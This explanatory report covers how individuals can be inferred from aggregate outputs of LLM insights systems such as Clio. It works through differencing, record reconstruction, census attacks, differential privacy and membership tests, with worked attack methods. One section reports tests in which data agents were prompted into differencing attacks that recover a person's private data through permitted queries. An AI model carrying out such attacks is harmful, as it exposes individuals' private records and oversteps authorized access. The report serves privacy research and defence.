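# Inferring individuals from aggregate outputs of language model agents

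## Aggregate outputs and the ways a person can be inferred from them

Companies and researchers now use language models to read more private text than any human team could, such as chat logs, interviews and case records, and then publish only general results. An aggregate output is a count, category description or summary that should describe many people's data and no single person's. Inferring individuals from aggregate outputs means using them, usually together with other information, to learn something about one particular person. Statisticians have studied this problem for decades in tables of numbers, but language models write the outputs as free text, which is harder to control. Language models can also find the other information by working as agents, which carry out a task in several steps with tools such as web search or a database.

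*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studied 249,834 conversations that people held with Anthropic's chatbot Claude between April 25 and May 9, 2026. Anthropic gave the Stanford researchers data on 891 clusters of similar conversations, but not the conversations themselves. Each cluster came with its size, a short description and tables breaking it down by language, type of request and other attributes. One cluster, titled "Restarts conversation", covers 0.8% of the conversations in which something went wrong, or roughly a thousand. According to its description, users started over after errors or unclear answers, and some supplied handoff documents.

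A reader might have a colleague who complained to her that May about having to restart a chat and paste in a handoff document. The description fits him, but it adds nothing to what he told her, and she cannot be sure that his chat was in the random sample. If the tables showed that nearly every conversation in the cluster concerned legal trouble, however, she would have reason to guess that his did too, even though he never mentioned it.

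Those clusters come from an insights system, in which language models read many private conversations and only aggregate outputs leave the system. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) lists similar platforms at several other providers, most of them poorly documented. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which introduced Anthropic's system, explains the motive. A provider wants to know what people do with its product, but the chats contain sensitive personal and business matters, and there are millions of messages a day. Anthropic also uses the system to catch abuse, and for that purpose it switches off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check and restricts the results to a few authorized staff.

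Much of the published output serves research. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin et al., 2025) matched a million chats to the US Labor Department's list of occupational tasks. Anthropic has since begun to sample conversations every day and to link usage data to survey answers (Anthropic, 2026). It says it also publishes because a handful of laboratories hold nearly all the data on real use (Anthropic, 2026), and in a 2026 pilot it let outside groups design their own studies. Outputs can also come from interviews. Anthropic has used a model to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries, and the same tool sorts the answers into themes and picks out illustrative quotations. These quotations are not aggregate outputs, even when they appear beside them, because each one is a single person's words.

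### How Clio turns chats into clusters

Anthropic renamed its Clio system Anthropic Insights in August 2026, according to a note on the original announcement, *Clio* (2024). Tamkin and colleagues trace several chats from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, through the system. In one, a player of the online game Roblox asks why a crew in "roblox jailbreak" would want ranked three-against-three matches when the top crews are online.

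The first step is facet extraction. A facet is a model's short answer to a fixed question about one conversation, in this case "What is the user's overall request for the assistant?" In the 2024 version, a small model, Claude 3 Haiku, answered in at most two sentences, under instructions to leave out names, locations, phone numbers, email addresses and all proper nouns. Its answer about the player mentions a crew in the game Jailbreak that might want to face top crews in ranked matches. The answer drops the player's phrasing but keeps nearly all the substance, including the proper noun "Jailbreak". Removing personal details at this step depends on the model following its instructions, which it did only in part here.

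An embedding model then converts each facet into a list of 768 numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts these lists into k groups. It starts with k provisional centers, assigns each facet to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its facets, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic adjusts k to the size of the dataset and keeps the exact values secret, because a spammer who knew them could work out how much traffic to send without it forming its own cluster.

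The minimum cluster size is the number of conversations or users below which the system withholds a group. Clio has a threshold for each, so one heavy user cannot fill a cluster alone. The thresholds vary by study. Handa and colleagues counted a task only if it appeared in at least 15 conversations from at least five accounts. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, reports every metric as an aggregate over more than 200 users, about 40 times the five-account minimum. Anthropic now also merges some clusters that fall short of the threshold, so a published cluster may combine unrelated activities.

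A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, writes a name of at most ten words and a two-sentence description for each cluster. It works from 50 randomly chosen facets in the cluster and, for contrast, the 50 closest facets outside it, without access to the transcripts. The Roblox question ended up under "Advise on competitive gaming strategies and rankings", which leaves out the name of the game. Anthropic wants summaries free of private details, but this is in tension with its request for names specific enough to distinguish a cluster from its neighbors and be useful in monitoring. Further passes group the clusters under broader headings.

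Finally, another model grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A score of 1 means the text could single out an individual, 3 means it might narrow the field to a few thousand people, and 5 means it identifies nobody. Anything below 3 fails. In a trial on 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found that about 10% of the raw chats scored 1 or 2, compared with about 1.5% of the facets. No cluster summary scored 3 or lower. The grader was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples, about half of which contained invented private details.

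Those are good results for what a summary reveals on its own. But the grader reads each summary without the tables around it, and a passing grade of 4 includes text that identifies someone only with "substantial additional context", which a colleague may well have. Tamkin and colleagues do not offer a formal guarantee. They write that rich text makes it difficult to apply differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change the probabilities of what a system releases. Annamalai and colleagues have since built an attack that inserts chats into a copy of the pipeline to extract a target's illness.

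### Four kinds of inference

Readers can work out a suppressed figure from the others in a table. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations, of which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. The system suppresses the figure for high frustration because it falls below the minimum, but a reader can subtract the other two from 100% and learn that one conversation showed high frustration.

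To extend Anthropic's example, suppose the cluster is about filing for personal bankruptcy and each conversation comes from a different person. Suppose also that another table assigns 20 of the 100 conversations to Norway, 12 with low frustration and 7 with medium. Those add up to 19, so the missing conversation must be from Norway. An attacker with these tables could attempt any of the following.

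- Reconstruction: recovering individual records from published statistics about them. The subtraction has already produced one record, which reads "Norway, bankruptcy, high frustration".
- Membership inference: working out whether a given person's data was among the data used. The attacker wants to know if Kari, a Norwegian shopkeeper, is one of the 100. A yes would be damaging by itself, since everyone in the cluster asked about bankruptcy.
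- Attribute inference: working out an undisclosed fact about a person. Kari has announced online that her shop is closing, and the attacker combines this with the tables to conclude that she is insolvent, without deciding which record is hers.
- Re-identification, also called deanonymization or linkage: attaching a real identity to a record or text that no longer carries a name. Kari once posted that a chatbot had driven her up the wall over a bankruptcy form, and the attacker puts her name to the reconstructed record.

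Anthropic counts the recovery of a suppressed figure as a privacy harm only if it leads to a disclosure about an identifiable person, small group or organization. That is defensible for a record with no name on it. Still, it means that the minimum cluster size limits what the company publishes but may not prevent a careful reader from recovering a group of one.

Learning about a population is different from learning about an individual, and it is the reason for publishing aggregates. Shao and colleagues found that about 24% of conversations seeking legal and financial guidance were high-stakes. A reader whose friend asks Claude about contracts might now estimate a one-in-four chance that any given one of those chats is high-stakes. The figure would still be 24% if the friend's conversation were removed from the dataset, so the reader learned it from everyone else's data. In the bankruptcy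 cluster, however, removing Kari's conversation leaves Norway with 19 entries, 12 low and 7 medium, and none missing. The inference disappears along with her data, which is good evidence that it was about her.

This test of leaving one person out can miss disclosures about small groups. If a cluster showed that nearly all the members of one small congregation were asking how to leave it, removing any single member would change little, yet the finding would expose every one of them. Anthropic therefore treats disclosure about a small, identifiable group as a separate harm. Reporting that some Claude users are looking for work is not such a disclosure, because this is true of millions of people and does not reveal whether any particular person is one of them.

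### What the attacker knows, and how to score the guesses

The attacker could not have identified Kari from the tables without her posts. Those posts are side information, meaning what an attacker already knows or can look up about the target. Anthropic limits side information to what a member of the public could reasonably obtain, including social media, public records, news archives and other published datasets, and assumes that the attacker has the most capable AI models available. Annamalai and colleagues use a broader definition. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and some symptoms, and may have heard them from a friend. The lunchtime remark about the handoff document counts only under the broader definition, since it isn't on any website. Agents mainly affect public side information, because searching through years of someone's posts for the one about a closing shop takes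 a human investigator hours.

Researchers score an attack by its precision, the share of guesses that are right, and its recall, the share of all targets that the attacker guesses correctly. Suppose an attacker has 1,000 targets, guesses about 100 of them and gets 90 right. Precision is 90% and recall is 9%. The attacker abstains, or chooses not to guess, on the other 900. If the same attacker had guessed about everyone and got 150 right, precision and recall would both be 15%. That attack would expose more people, but the attacker would not know which 150 guesses to believe. The low recall of the first attack does not protect the 90 people it exposes.

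Both rates also need a baseline. If 60% of the targets have the same illness, an attacker who guesses that illness for every target reaches 60% precision without looking at any release.

### Narrowing eight billion people to a few

It takes few ordinary facts to identify a person, and the information needed can be measured in bits. One bit halves the number of candidates. The world has about 8 billion people, and 2 to the power of 33 is about 8.6 billion, so identifying one person takes about 33 bits. A fact shared by a fraction p of people reduces the candidates to that fraction, so it supplies log2(1/p) bits. For example, a fact that fits one person in eight supplies three bits.

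An anonymous writer might inadvertently reveal that she lives in Norway, works as a nurse and is a woman, along with her birth year and the town where she lives, which has a hospital. The shares below are illustrative round figures.

| Cue | Share if the cues were independent | Bits | Share among people who fit the cues above | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives in Norway | 1 in 1,430 | 10.48 | 1 in 1,430 | 10.48 |
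| Works as a nurse | 1 in 50 | 5.64 | 1 in 50 | 5.64 |
| Is a woman | 1 in 2 | 1.00 | 9 in 10 | 0.15 |
| Was born in a given year | 1 in 75 | 6.23 | 1 in 45 | 5.49 |
| Lives in a given town | 1 in 200 | 7.64 | 1 in 100 | 6.64 |
| Total bits | | 31.0 | | 28.4 |
| People left | | about 4 | | about 22 |

The columns for independent cues add up the bits from each cue and leave about four people. This overstates what the attacker learns, because the cues overlap. Most nurses are women, so once the attacker knows the job, the sex adds almost nothing. Nurses are of working age, so any one birth year in that range is more common among them than in the general population, and nurses make up a larger share of the population in a hospital town than elsewhere. The correct sum for two cues A and B is log2(1/P(A)) + log2(1/P(B given A)), where the second term counts only what B adds to A. Calculated with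 this formula, the total for the five cues is 2.6 bits lower, which leaves six times as many candidates.

Overlap between cues makes people who fit the common pattern harder to identify. Only one nurse in ten is a man, so if the writer had been a man, his sex would have provided 3.3 bits of information instead of 1, and the same five cues would have narrowed the candidates to two or three people.

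To pick out one person from a list of 22 candidates, the attacker needs another cue or a staff directory to check. One wrong cue can also produce the wrong list, as when a birth year that is off by one leads to 22 other women. But an attacker may not need to identify one person. Anthropic regards narrowing a cluster to twenty real people who want advice on ending a relationship as much more serious than narrowing one to twenty who like swimming.

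Statisticians call cues of this sort quasi-identifiers, a term that Tore Dalenius introduced in 1986 for facts that don't identify anyone on their own but can in combination. Latanya Sweeney gave the best-known demonstration. In the mid-1990s, a Massachusetts agency gave researchers the hospital records of state employees, without names but with zip code, birth date and sex. Sweeney, then a graduate student, bought the voter roll of the city of Cambridge for 20 dollars and used it to find the record of the governor, William Weld. She later estimated that those three facts could together identify 87% of people in the United States. This is unsurprising, because singling out one of some 250 million Americans took about 28 bits of information, and a full birth date supplies nearly 15, sex 1, and a zip code about 15 on average.

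Sweeney started from a file with one row per patient, but an insights system publishes no such rows. The clusters that Shao and colleagues received do come with breakdowns by country, language, model version and number of turns, any of which could serve as a quasi-identifier. To use them as Sweeney used zip codes, an attacker would first have to reconstruct individual rows from the tables.

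## Mathematical results on reconstructing records from statistics

An attacker could obtain the Norwegian record by subtraction despite the minimum cluster size. This method, which statisticians call differencing, also works on large groups. Suppose a company lets managers ask how many employees have claimed for mental health treatment, but refuses to answer about groups of fewer than 15. A manager asks about all 200 employees and learns that 31 have claimed. She then asks about the 199 who joined before June 1 and learns that 30 have. The remaining employee is Tom, so he has claimed. Both groups are far above the minimum size, and neither count alone reveals whether Tom has claimed.

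The company could refuse the second question, but two managers could ask one question each and share the answers. It could instead add a random error of up to 2 to every count. The manager might then get 32 and 29, or 30 and 31, and learn little about Tom. But she can also compare the count for the sales staff plus Tom with the count for the sales staff alone, then do the same with the engineers, the commuters and so on. Each pair of counts gives another estimate of Tom's value, with new random errors. The average of 100 such estimates is usually within about 0.2 of the true value, which is close enough to distinguish 0 from 1.

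### How much error prevents reconstruction

In *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003), Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out how much error a system's answers need to prevent an attacker from reconstructing its records. Their database is a list of n secret bits, one per person, such as 1 for employees who have made a claim and 0 for the rest. A query counts the 1s in any chosen subset of people, and the system's answer may be wrong by at most E. The attacker knows who is in each subset and wants to recover the list.

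The first result concerns an attacker with unlimited time who asks about every possible subset. She then checks all 2^n possible lists and keeps any list whose counts are all within E of the answers. The true list passes this test, so she keeps at least one. Any list she keeps has at most 4E wrong bits, for the following reason.

1. Take the people whose true bit is 1 but who have a 0 in the surviving list, and say there are m of them.
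2. The attacker has asked about this group. The true count is m, so the answer was at least m − E.
3. The surviving list gives a count of 0 for the group, and it passed the test, so the answer was at most E.
4. Therefore m − E ≤ E, and m is at most 2E.
5. The same argument applies to people whose true bit is 0 but who have a 1 in the surviving list, which adds at most another 2E.

With 1,000 people and errors of up to 5, the attacker gets at least 980 bits right but needs 2^1000 answers, which no system could give. *Differential privacy and noisy confidentiality concepts for European population statistics* (2020) therefore treats this case as having little practical relevance.

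The better-known result needs far fewer queries. As *Lower bounds in differential privacy* (2011) states it, about n log² n random subset queries are enough to recover all but a vanishing share of n people's bits if the errors are well below √n, which is 100 for 10,000 people.

The square root comes from the way random counts vary. Suppose a candidate list for 10,000 people has 1,000 wrong bits. A random subset contains about half of them, and those that raise the count partly cancel those that lower it, so the candidate's count typically differs from the true one by about √1000 / 2, or 16. If the system's errors never exceed 2, a candidate survives a query only if its count is within 4 of the true one, which happens at most about 22% of the time. After 5,000 random queries, almost certainly no list with that many mistakes survives, even though there are up to 2^10,000 of them. With errors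 of up to 100, many such lists would pass nearly every query.

Nobody can check 2^10,000 lists one by one. Linear programming, a standard method for solving large sets of linear constraints, avoids this search by letting each unknown bit be any number between 0 and 1. Each answer then becomes a constraint on a sum of these numbers. Software quickly finds values that satisfy all the constraints, and the attacker rounds each value to 0 or 1.

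*How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) correctly argues that this theory does not mean every database can be uniquely reconstructed. The theorem assumes strictly limited errors, many suitable queries and an attacker who knows which people each query covers. Whether real systems meet these conditions is an empirical question.

### A test on the Diffix query system

Diffix, a commercial product from Aircloak, came close to meeting them. It sits between an analyst and a database and answers unlimited counting queries. It adds normally distributed noise, with more noise for each condition in the query, and withholds small counts. From December 2017 to May 2018, Aircloak offered prizes of up to $5,000 for successful attacks.

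Cohen and Nissim (2018), in *Linear Program Reconstruction in Practice*, attacked a table of 827 real loans from a Czech bank. They knew the clients' identification numbers and wanted to find out which loans had the status "C". Their main difficulty was querying random subsets of clients, because listing clients individually would have required many conditions and added a lot of noise. Instead, they used the identification numbers to select nearly random subsets with very few conditions. A typical query multiplied each number by a prime, raised the result to a power such as 0.7, and included the client if a certain decimal digit met a condition.

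They sent 3,500 of these queries about the 73 clients numbered between 2000 and 3000. The noise had a standard deviation of 4, about half the square root of 73. Since normal noise has no maximum, they used a later version of the linear program, which finds the values that minimize the total error. It recovered the status of all 73 loans. The attack also recovered every loan status in three other ranges, with 110, 130 and 142 clients.

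In simulations with 100 clients and the same noise, Cohen and Nissim found that 1,150 queries gave more than 95% accuracy and 2,050 gave more than 99%. With 2,550 queries, accuracy fell below 95% once the standard deviation of the noise reached 7. Each program took less than four seconds to solve on a laptop. They also simulated an attacker who did not know the identification numbers. Of 100 possible numbers, 12 were in use, and the attack found 11 with no false positives.

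Aircloak says it has fixed the weakness. According to *Diffix Elm* (2022), which describes a later version, analysts can no longer specify which people an answer includes. A similar attack remains possible if the table has a text column of random characters, such as account codes, and the attacker already knows them.

### The reconstruction of the 2010 US census

Nobody can send 3,500 invented questions to a census, because the agency decides which tables to publish. The review *Anonymization* identifies only one known successful linear reconstruction from real, fixed statistics like these, which the US Census Bureau carried out on its own 2010 tables.

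The U.S. Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for individual blocks, the smallest areas it uses. To protect privacy, it had swapped some households between locations before computing these statistics. In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, the latest published version of the work, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2025) used 34 sets of tables to reconstruct the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity recorded for each of 308.7 million residents.

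Some blocks are small enough to reconstruct by hand. One in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table lists a White person there, another a White male aged 25 to 29, and a third someone who is not Hispanic. Together, the tables give a full record that appears in none of them. For larger blocks, the team wrote each published count as an equation and used software to search for a set of records that satisfied all the equations.

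A set of records can fit the tables and still be wrong. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit, and that the Bureau had picked one of them. The Bureau's team had already begun to study this problem in early 2019. Abowd and colleagues calculated the greatest possible difference between two sets of records that both match the tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, the difference was zero, which means only one set of records fits. One such block, in Alabama, has 16 residents. An attacker can do this calculation from public data to learn which blocks' reconstructions to trust.

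That answers Muralidhar's objection for those 97 million people when ages are grouped, but exact ages are much less certain. The rebuilt records matched people's real census responses 91.9% of the time with grouped ages, but only 46.6% of the time with exact ages.

The critics have since changed their argument. Muralidhar and Ruggles (2024), in *Escalation of Commitment*, show that simple arithmetic on a few tables recovers sex, age group, race and ethnicity for over 90% of the population. They doubt that the Bureau could have overlooked this, and suggest that it once considered the risk of identification very small. Reconstructed records have no names, so the remaining dispute is over whether an attacker can match them to the right people.

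To test this, the Bureau linked the reconstructed records to commercial databases that contained names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. If a database listed a 58-year-old woman on a block and the reconstruction had a woman aged 55 to 59 there, the attacker would take her race and ethnicity from the reconstructed record. The Bureau then checked these inferences against each person's real response.

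Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), in *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, argued that chance explains most of the matches in the Bureau's earlier results. They filled 10,000 simulated blocks with people of random age and sex, and found that a randomly chosen age and sex matched someone on the block 52.6% of the time. Guessing that everyone has the block's most common race and ethnicity is right in 77.8% of cases. These rates imply that 40.9% of random records would match a resident on all four traits, close to the 46.48% the Bureau had reported for its reconstruction.

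Muralidhar and Ruggles add that only 17.4% of people are unique on their block by sex and age group. If ten White, non-Hispanic women aged 22 to 24 live on a block, the Census Bureau's procedure randomly assigns their names to ten identical records, then counts all ten as confirmed. Muralidhar and Ruggles call this circular because the names come from the commercial file, not the census tables.

In reply, Abowd and colleagues say that Ruggles and Van Riper inflated the chance rate by letting many records match the same person. They also added the missing comparison with guessing, using two methods. One always guesses the most common combination of race and ethnicity on the block, and the other guesses each combination in proportion to how common it is there. The table gives the precision of each method with the commercial data. The "exposed minority" are people who are the only ones of their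 sex and age group on their block, do not have its most common combination of race and ethnicity, and live on a block with only one possible reconstruction.

| People | Reconstruction | Most common | In proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| The exposed minority | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |

For the population as a whole, the critics are right, and guessing the most common combination does better than the reconstruction. But the people in the exposed minority are unique, so the procedure does not assign their names at random, and neither guesser comes close to 95% for them. If one of them had not answered the census, the record that identifies them would not exist, so this is a disclosure about individuals by the test of leaving one person out.

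Still, 95% overstates how sure a real attacker could be, because Abowd and colleagues calculated it only for people whom the commercial data placed on the right block. Of 286.7 million commercial records on census blocks, 106.3 million agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group, and an attacker could not easily tell which ones. An employer or government office with current addresses would do better. In the team's simulation, such an attacker correctly inferred the race and ethnicity of about 2.3 million of the 3.4 million people in the exposed minority, with 95.2% precision.

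Race is also only mildly sensitive. Ruggles and Van Riper note that census answers are often available from voter registrations or property records. The Bureau's team replies that the same method could reveal a same-sex marriage or an adoption. But it has not published a reconstruction of family relationships, and Muralidhar and Ruggles expect that the tables would allow too many solutions. According to *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, there is no documented case of an outsider revealing an identified person's answers. This is weak evidence of safety, because a successful attacker would have little reason to announce the attack.

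### Differential privacy

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census in response to these attacks. The definition applies to a procedure M that uses randomness to turn a dataset into a release. M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible releases,

P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With ε = 1, adding or removing one person can make any outcome at most 2.72 times as likely. A count changes by at most 1 when one person joins or leaves, so a publisher can meet the definition by adding noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. For ε = 1, this noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the manager's counts of 31 and 30 would reveal little about Tom.

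If two releases about the same people use independent noise and satisfy the definition with ε₁ and ε₂, together they satisfy it with ε₁ + ε₂, because the probabilities multiply. If a company published statistics every week with ε = 0.5, the total after a year would be 26 for somebody who used its product every week, but 0.5 for somebody whose data went into only one release.

This rule would have stopped the attack on Diffix. To answer 3,500 queries with a total ε of 1, a system could use an ε of only 1/3,500 for each, so the noise would need a scale of 3,500 on counts that could not exceed 142. A relaxed definition, which allows a small probability δ of exceeding the limit, lets the noise grow with the square root of the number of queries, but with δ at one in a million, the scale would still be in the hundreds. A differentially private system has to limit how many accurate answers it gives,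 while Diffix offered an unlimited number.

The inequality also limits how much the release can change an attacker's beliefs. By Bayes' rule, the release can multiply her odds that Tom has claimed by at most e^ε. If she starts with a belief of 1%, her odds are 1 to 99. With ε = 1, they rise to at most 2.72 to 99, or about 2.7%. With ε = 5, the same 1% could rise to 60%. The limit holds whatever else she knows, even if she has everyone's data except Tom's, because that knowledge is already part of her starting belief.

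Differential privacy allows inferences about a person from other people's data. In an example from Abowd and colleagues, anyone can infer that a resident of Lincoln County, West Virginia, is probably White, because 96.7% of the county's residents identified as White alone. Small groups also get weaker protection than individuals. With ε = 1, the data of a family of five can change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e^5, or about 148. Similarly, a chatbot company that applies the definition to single conversations protects a user with a hundred conversations much less than a user with one.

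The guarantee is useful only when ε is small. Muralidhar and Ruggles report that the Bureau began with 4.2 for the 2020 census but settled on 39.91 for data on individuals after complaints about accuracy. At that value, e^ε is about 215 quadrillion, so the formal limit on an attacker's odds is practically meaningless. But when Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 data, the precision of their attack on the exposed minority fell from 95.4% to 21.7%, about the same as guessing in proportion. These findings are compatible because the formal limit covers every possible attacker, while the Bureau measured only one attack. A better attack might recover more from the same tables.

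In June 2026, the Commerce Department banned statistical noise at the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, as Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*. Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, which many other researchers co-signed, warns that the order returns both agencies to methods from the early 1970s. She expects less useful statistics, weaker privacy protection or both.

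### What carries over to free text

An insights system, like a census, produces answers to a fixed set of questions about its users. Each facet is a question applied to every conversation. Each published count is a query over a group, or over an intersection of groups when it is broken down by country or language. Rounding percentages to whole numbers in a cluster of 1,000 conversations introduces an error of up to 5 in a count. This is well below the square root of 1,000, about 32, so rounding alone does not rule out reconstruction.

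The small number of tables is a better protection. For 1,000 conversations, n log² n is roughly 100,000 queries, while a published cluster might come with a few dozen breakdowns. The attacker also needs to know whom each count covers. She can tell that Kari would be counted in the row for Norway, but not whether Kari's conversation is in the cluster. A full Diffix-style reconstruction is therefore unlikely from a release like the one Shao and colleagues received.

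Individual records can be exposed even when a release contains too few statistics to reconstruct the whole dataset. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) describes a method for this case that generates candidate claims about the private data, then checks whether each one must be true given the published figures. A claim about the missing Norwegian conversation in the bankruptcy cluster would pass this check, because no other record would make the totals add up.

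The cluster descriptions are harder to analyze because no theorem gives the number of queries a paragraph is equivalent to. In the cluster about restarted chats, the phrase about users who supplied handoff documents suggests that at least one or two of the 50 sampled facets mentioned them, but the number could be two or twenty. A mathematical analysis would require knowing how the wording would change if one facet were different, and nobody can calculate this for a language model.

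The same difficulty arises with differential privacy. If one facet mentions a rare disease, the model might name the disease in the description with a probability of 1%. Without that facet, the probability might be one in a billion. That ratio of ten million corresponds to an ε of about 16, even though the disease would appear only once in a hundred runs. Insights systems built on differential privacy have to limit each person's influence before a model writes anything, and differentially private training applies a similar limit while a model learns.

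Text may reveal information that even a careful reader doesn't notice. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026), attackers learned to infer private context from statistical patterns in outputs that looked harmless. The models that produced those outputs had direct access to the private context, whereas a cluster description combines 50 facets, which probably makes any such trace of one person much fainter.

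### Agents that attempt reconstruction

Some agents can already plan a differencing attack. *Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested six data agents, which answer plain-language questions by querying a company's database. In one example, an attacker asks for the total tax paid in all regions and then for the total without the North, where only one taxpayer lives. The difference is that person's tax. In another version, the attacker states only a general goal, and the agent splits it into queries that the rules allow and combines the answers.

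Wang and colleagues tried 25 such prompts on each system. Between 20% and 40% succeeded on the four open-source agents, compared with one prompt (4%) on Databricks' commercial agent and three (12%) on Google's BigQuery. The rate varied widely with the underlying model. On one open-source agent, it was 40% with DeepSeek-V3.2, 8% with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and 4% with a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have since replaced these. Low rates may partly reflect refusals. The team counted any unauthorized effect as a success, so the rates do not measure how many records an agent recovered or how accurate they were.

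These agents had direct access to the database, sometimes with broader permissions than the user. An outsider with only published tables has a harder task, which two related experiments do not test either. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* (2025), an attacker pieces together a secret from harmless individual facts, not statistics, that several agents each hold. *InferPilot* (2026) presents an agent that carries out inference attacks without human help, but its targets are machine-learning services.

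As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have given an agent a fixed set of released tables and scored the records it reconstructed. The programming is unlikely to stop an agent, since Cohen and Nissim's programs ran in seconds and Muralidhar and Ruggles needed only arithmetic. An agent would more likely lack enough suitable statistics, or the side information needed to link a record to a name.

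## Statistical tests for whether a person's data was included

An attacker with too few statistics to reconstruct a person's record may still be able to tell whether that person's data was included. This is called membership inference, or tracing among statisticians. As in the bankruptcy cluster, learning that someone was included can do harm by itself. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of a drug trial and the patient records of an abortion clinic. Someone who learns that a neighbor took part in a trial of an HIV treatment also learns that the neighbor almost certainly has HIV.

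### The test of Homer and colleagues

*Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that anyone with a copy of a person's genetic data could use averages over a group's DNA to test whether that person was in the group. Geneticists had been publishing such averages for groups of patients with a disease, listing how common each of several hundred thousand genetic variants was, and had assumed that the averages hid the individuals. The paper focused mainly on forensics, where the same test can detect a suspect's DNA in a mixed sample.

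Let y_j be the target's value for variant j, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 for someone with no copies, one copy or two. Let m_j be the published average for the group, and p_j the average in a reference population of similar ancestry. For each variant, the attacker calculates

D_j = |y_j − p_j| − |y_j − m_j|.

This is positive if the target is closer to the group than to the reference population. Suppose the average for a variant is 0.30 in the reference population and 0.31 in the group. For a target with two copies, D_j is 0.70 − 0.69, or 0.01. For a target with none, it is 0.30 − 0.31, or −0.01. Neither number means much, because the two averages could easily differ that much by chance. But if the target is in the group, her own data has pulled every one of its averages slightly toward her, so the positive values should outweigh the negative ones. The attacker adds up all d values and divides by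 the amount that the sum would typically vary by chance:

T = (D_1 + D_2 + … + D_d) / (s√d),

where s is the standard deviation of the D_j. For an outsider, T should be close to 0, and it would exceed 3 only about once in 740 tries.

Homer and colleagues tried this on DNA mixtures they had prepared in the laboratory and detected people who had contributed less than 0.1% of the DNA. In response, the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, restricted access to such averages from studies they fund.

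The reference population has to match the group. If the patients were mostly Finnish and the reference population was not, T would be high for almost any Finn, including those who were not in the study.

### Why more attributes help the attacker

In a group of n people, each person shifts the average of an attribute by about 1/n of their distance from it. Over d attributes, these shifts add up to a signal proportional to d/n. Each average also varies by about 1/√n depending on who else is in the group. If the attributes are independent, these random variations partly cancel, and the total noise grows only as √(d/n). The ratio of signal to noise is therefore about √(d/n), which rises with the number of attributes and falls with the number of people.

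Suppose an attacker tests whether people belong to a group of 1,000, and sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of outsiders (its false-positive rate). In an idealized calculation, the test then correctly flags about 2% of members (its true-positive rate) if the publisher has released 100 averages for the group, 9% with 1,000 and 80% with 10,000.

That calculation assumes exact averages and a large reference population. Dwork, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts*, proved that an attacker can manage with much less. They code each attribute as +1 or −1, and their attacker has the data of just one reference person, z, drawn at random from the same population as the target. Given published averages q_j, the attacker concludes that the target is in the dataset if

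q_1(y_1 − z_1) + … + q_d(y_d − z_d) > √(8d ln(1/δ)).

An outsider passes this test with a probability of at most δ, however inaccurate the averages are. But the number of attributes must grow roughly with n² instead of n, and the attacker may be able to trace only one member. With more reference people and more accurate averages, the number needed falls back toward n.

The membership attack works even when the published averages are wrong by a small fixed amount, which for counts means an error proportional to n, the number of people in the dataset. Reconstruction fails once errors reach about √n, so a publisher could add enough noise to prevent reconstruction and still reveal who was in the dataset. According to Dwork and colleagues, stopping their attack takes nearly as much noise as differential privacy requires.

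By this reasoning, a few dozen breakdowns of a cluster of 1,000 conversations should reveal almost nothing about a typical member. But the calculation assumes every attribute is equally informative, and some published counts cover only a handful of people.

### A test with fewer statistics than people

Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2026), in *Automated Privacy Risk Estimation of Limited Fixed Aggregate Statistics*, measured the risk to people exposed by aggregate counts. They drew a dataset of roughly 450 people from each of ten large US census blocks. They then released randomly chosen exact counts from the Census Bureau's standard tables, such as sex by age, at a rate of about one count for every four people.

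The attacker knows the target's full record and wants to know whether it is in the dataset. A solver first checks whether the counts allow only one answer. If both answers are possible, the attacker simulates 20,000 similar datasets, some with the target and some without, and trains a simple classifier to predict from the counts whether the target is included.

The attack reached an AUC (the area under the curve of true-positive rate against false-positive rate) of 0.85, so a random member had an 85% chance of scoring higher than a random outsider. Guessing would give 50%. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the attack identified 10% of members. The Census Bureau's reconstruction method, adapted to the same task, did no better than guessing.

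Mao and colleagues also used their method for attribute inference. To stop the attacker from guessing ethnicity from race, they replaced each person's recorded Hispanic origin with the result of a coin flip. The attack recovered that result for 14% of targets at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and for 10% when the attacker had only the released counts to run the simulations from.

These rates are high for so few statistics, probably because of the small counts. If a table shows no men aged 83, an 83-year-old man cannot be in the dataset. An insights system with a minimum cluster size would withhold many of the most revealing counts, so the same attack would probably do worse against its tables.

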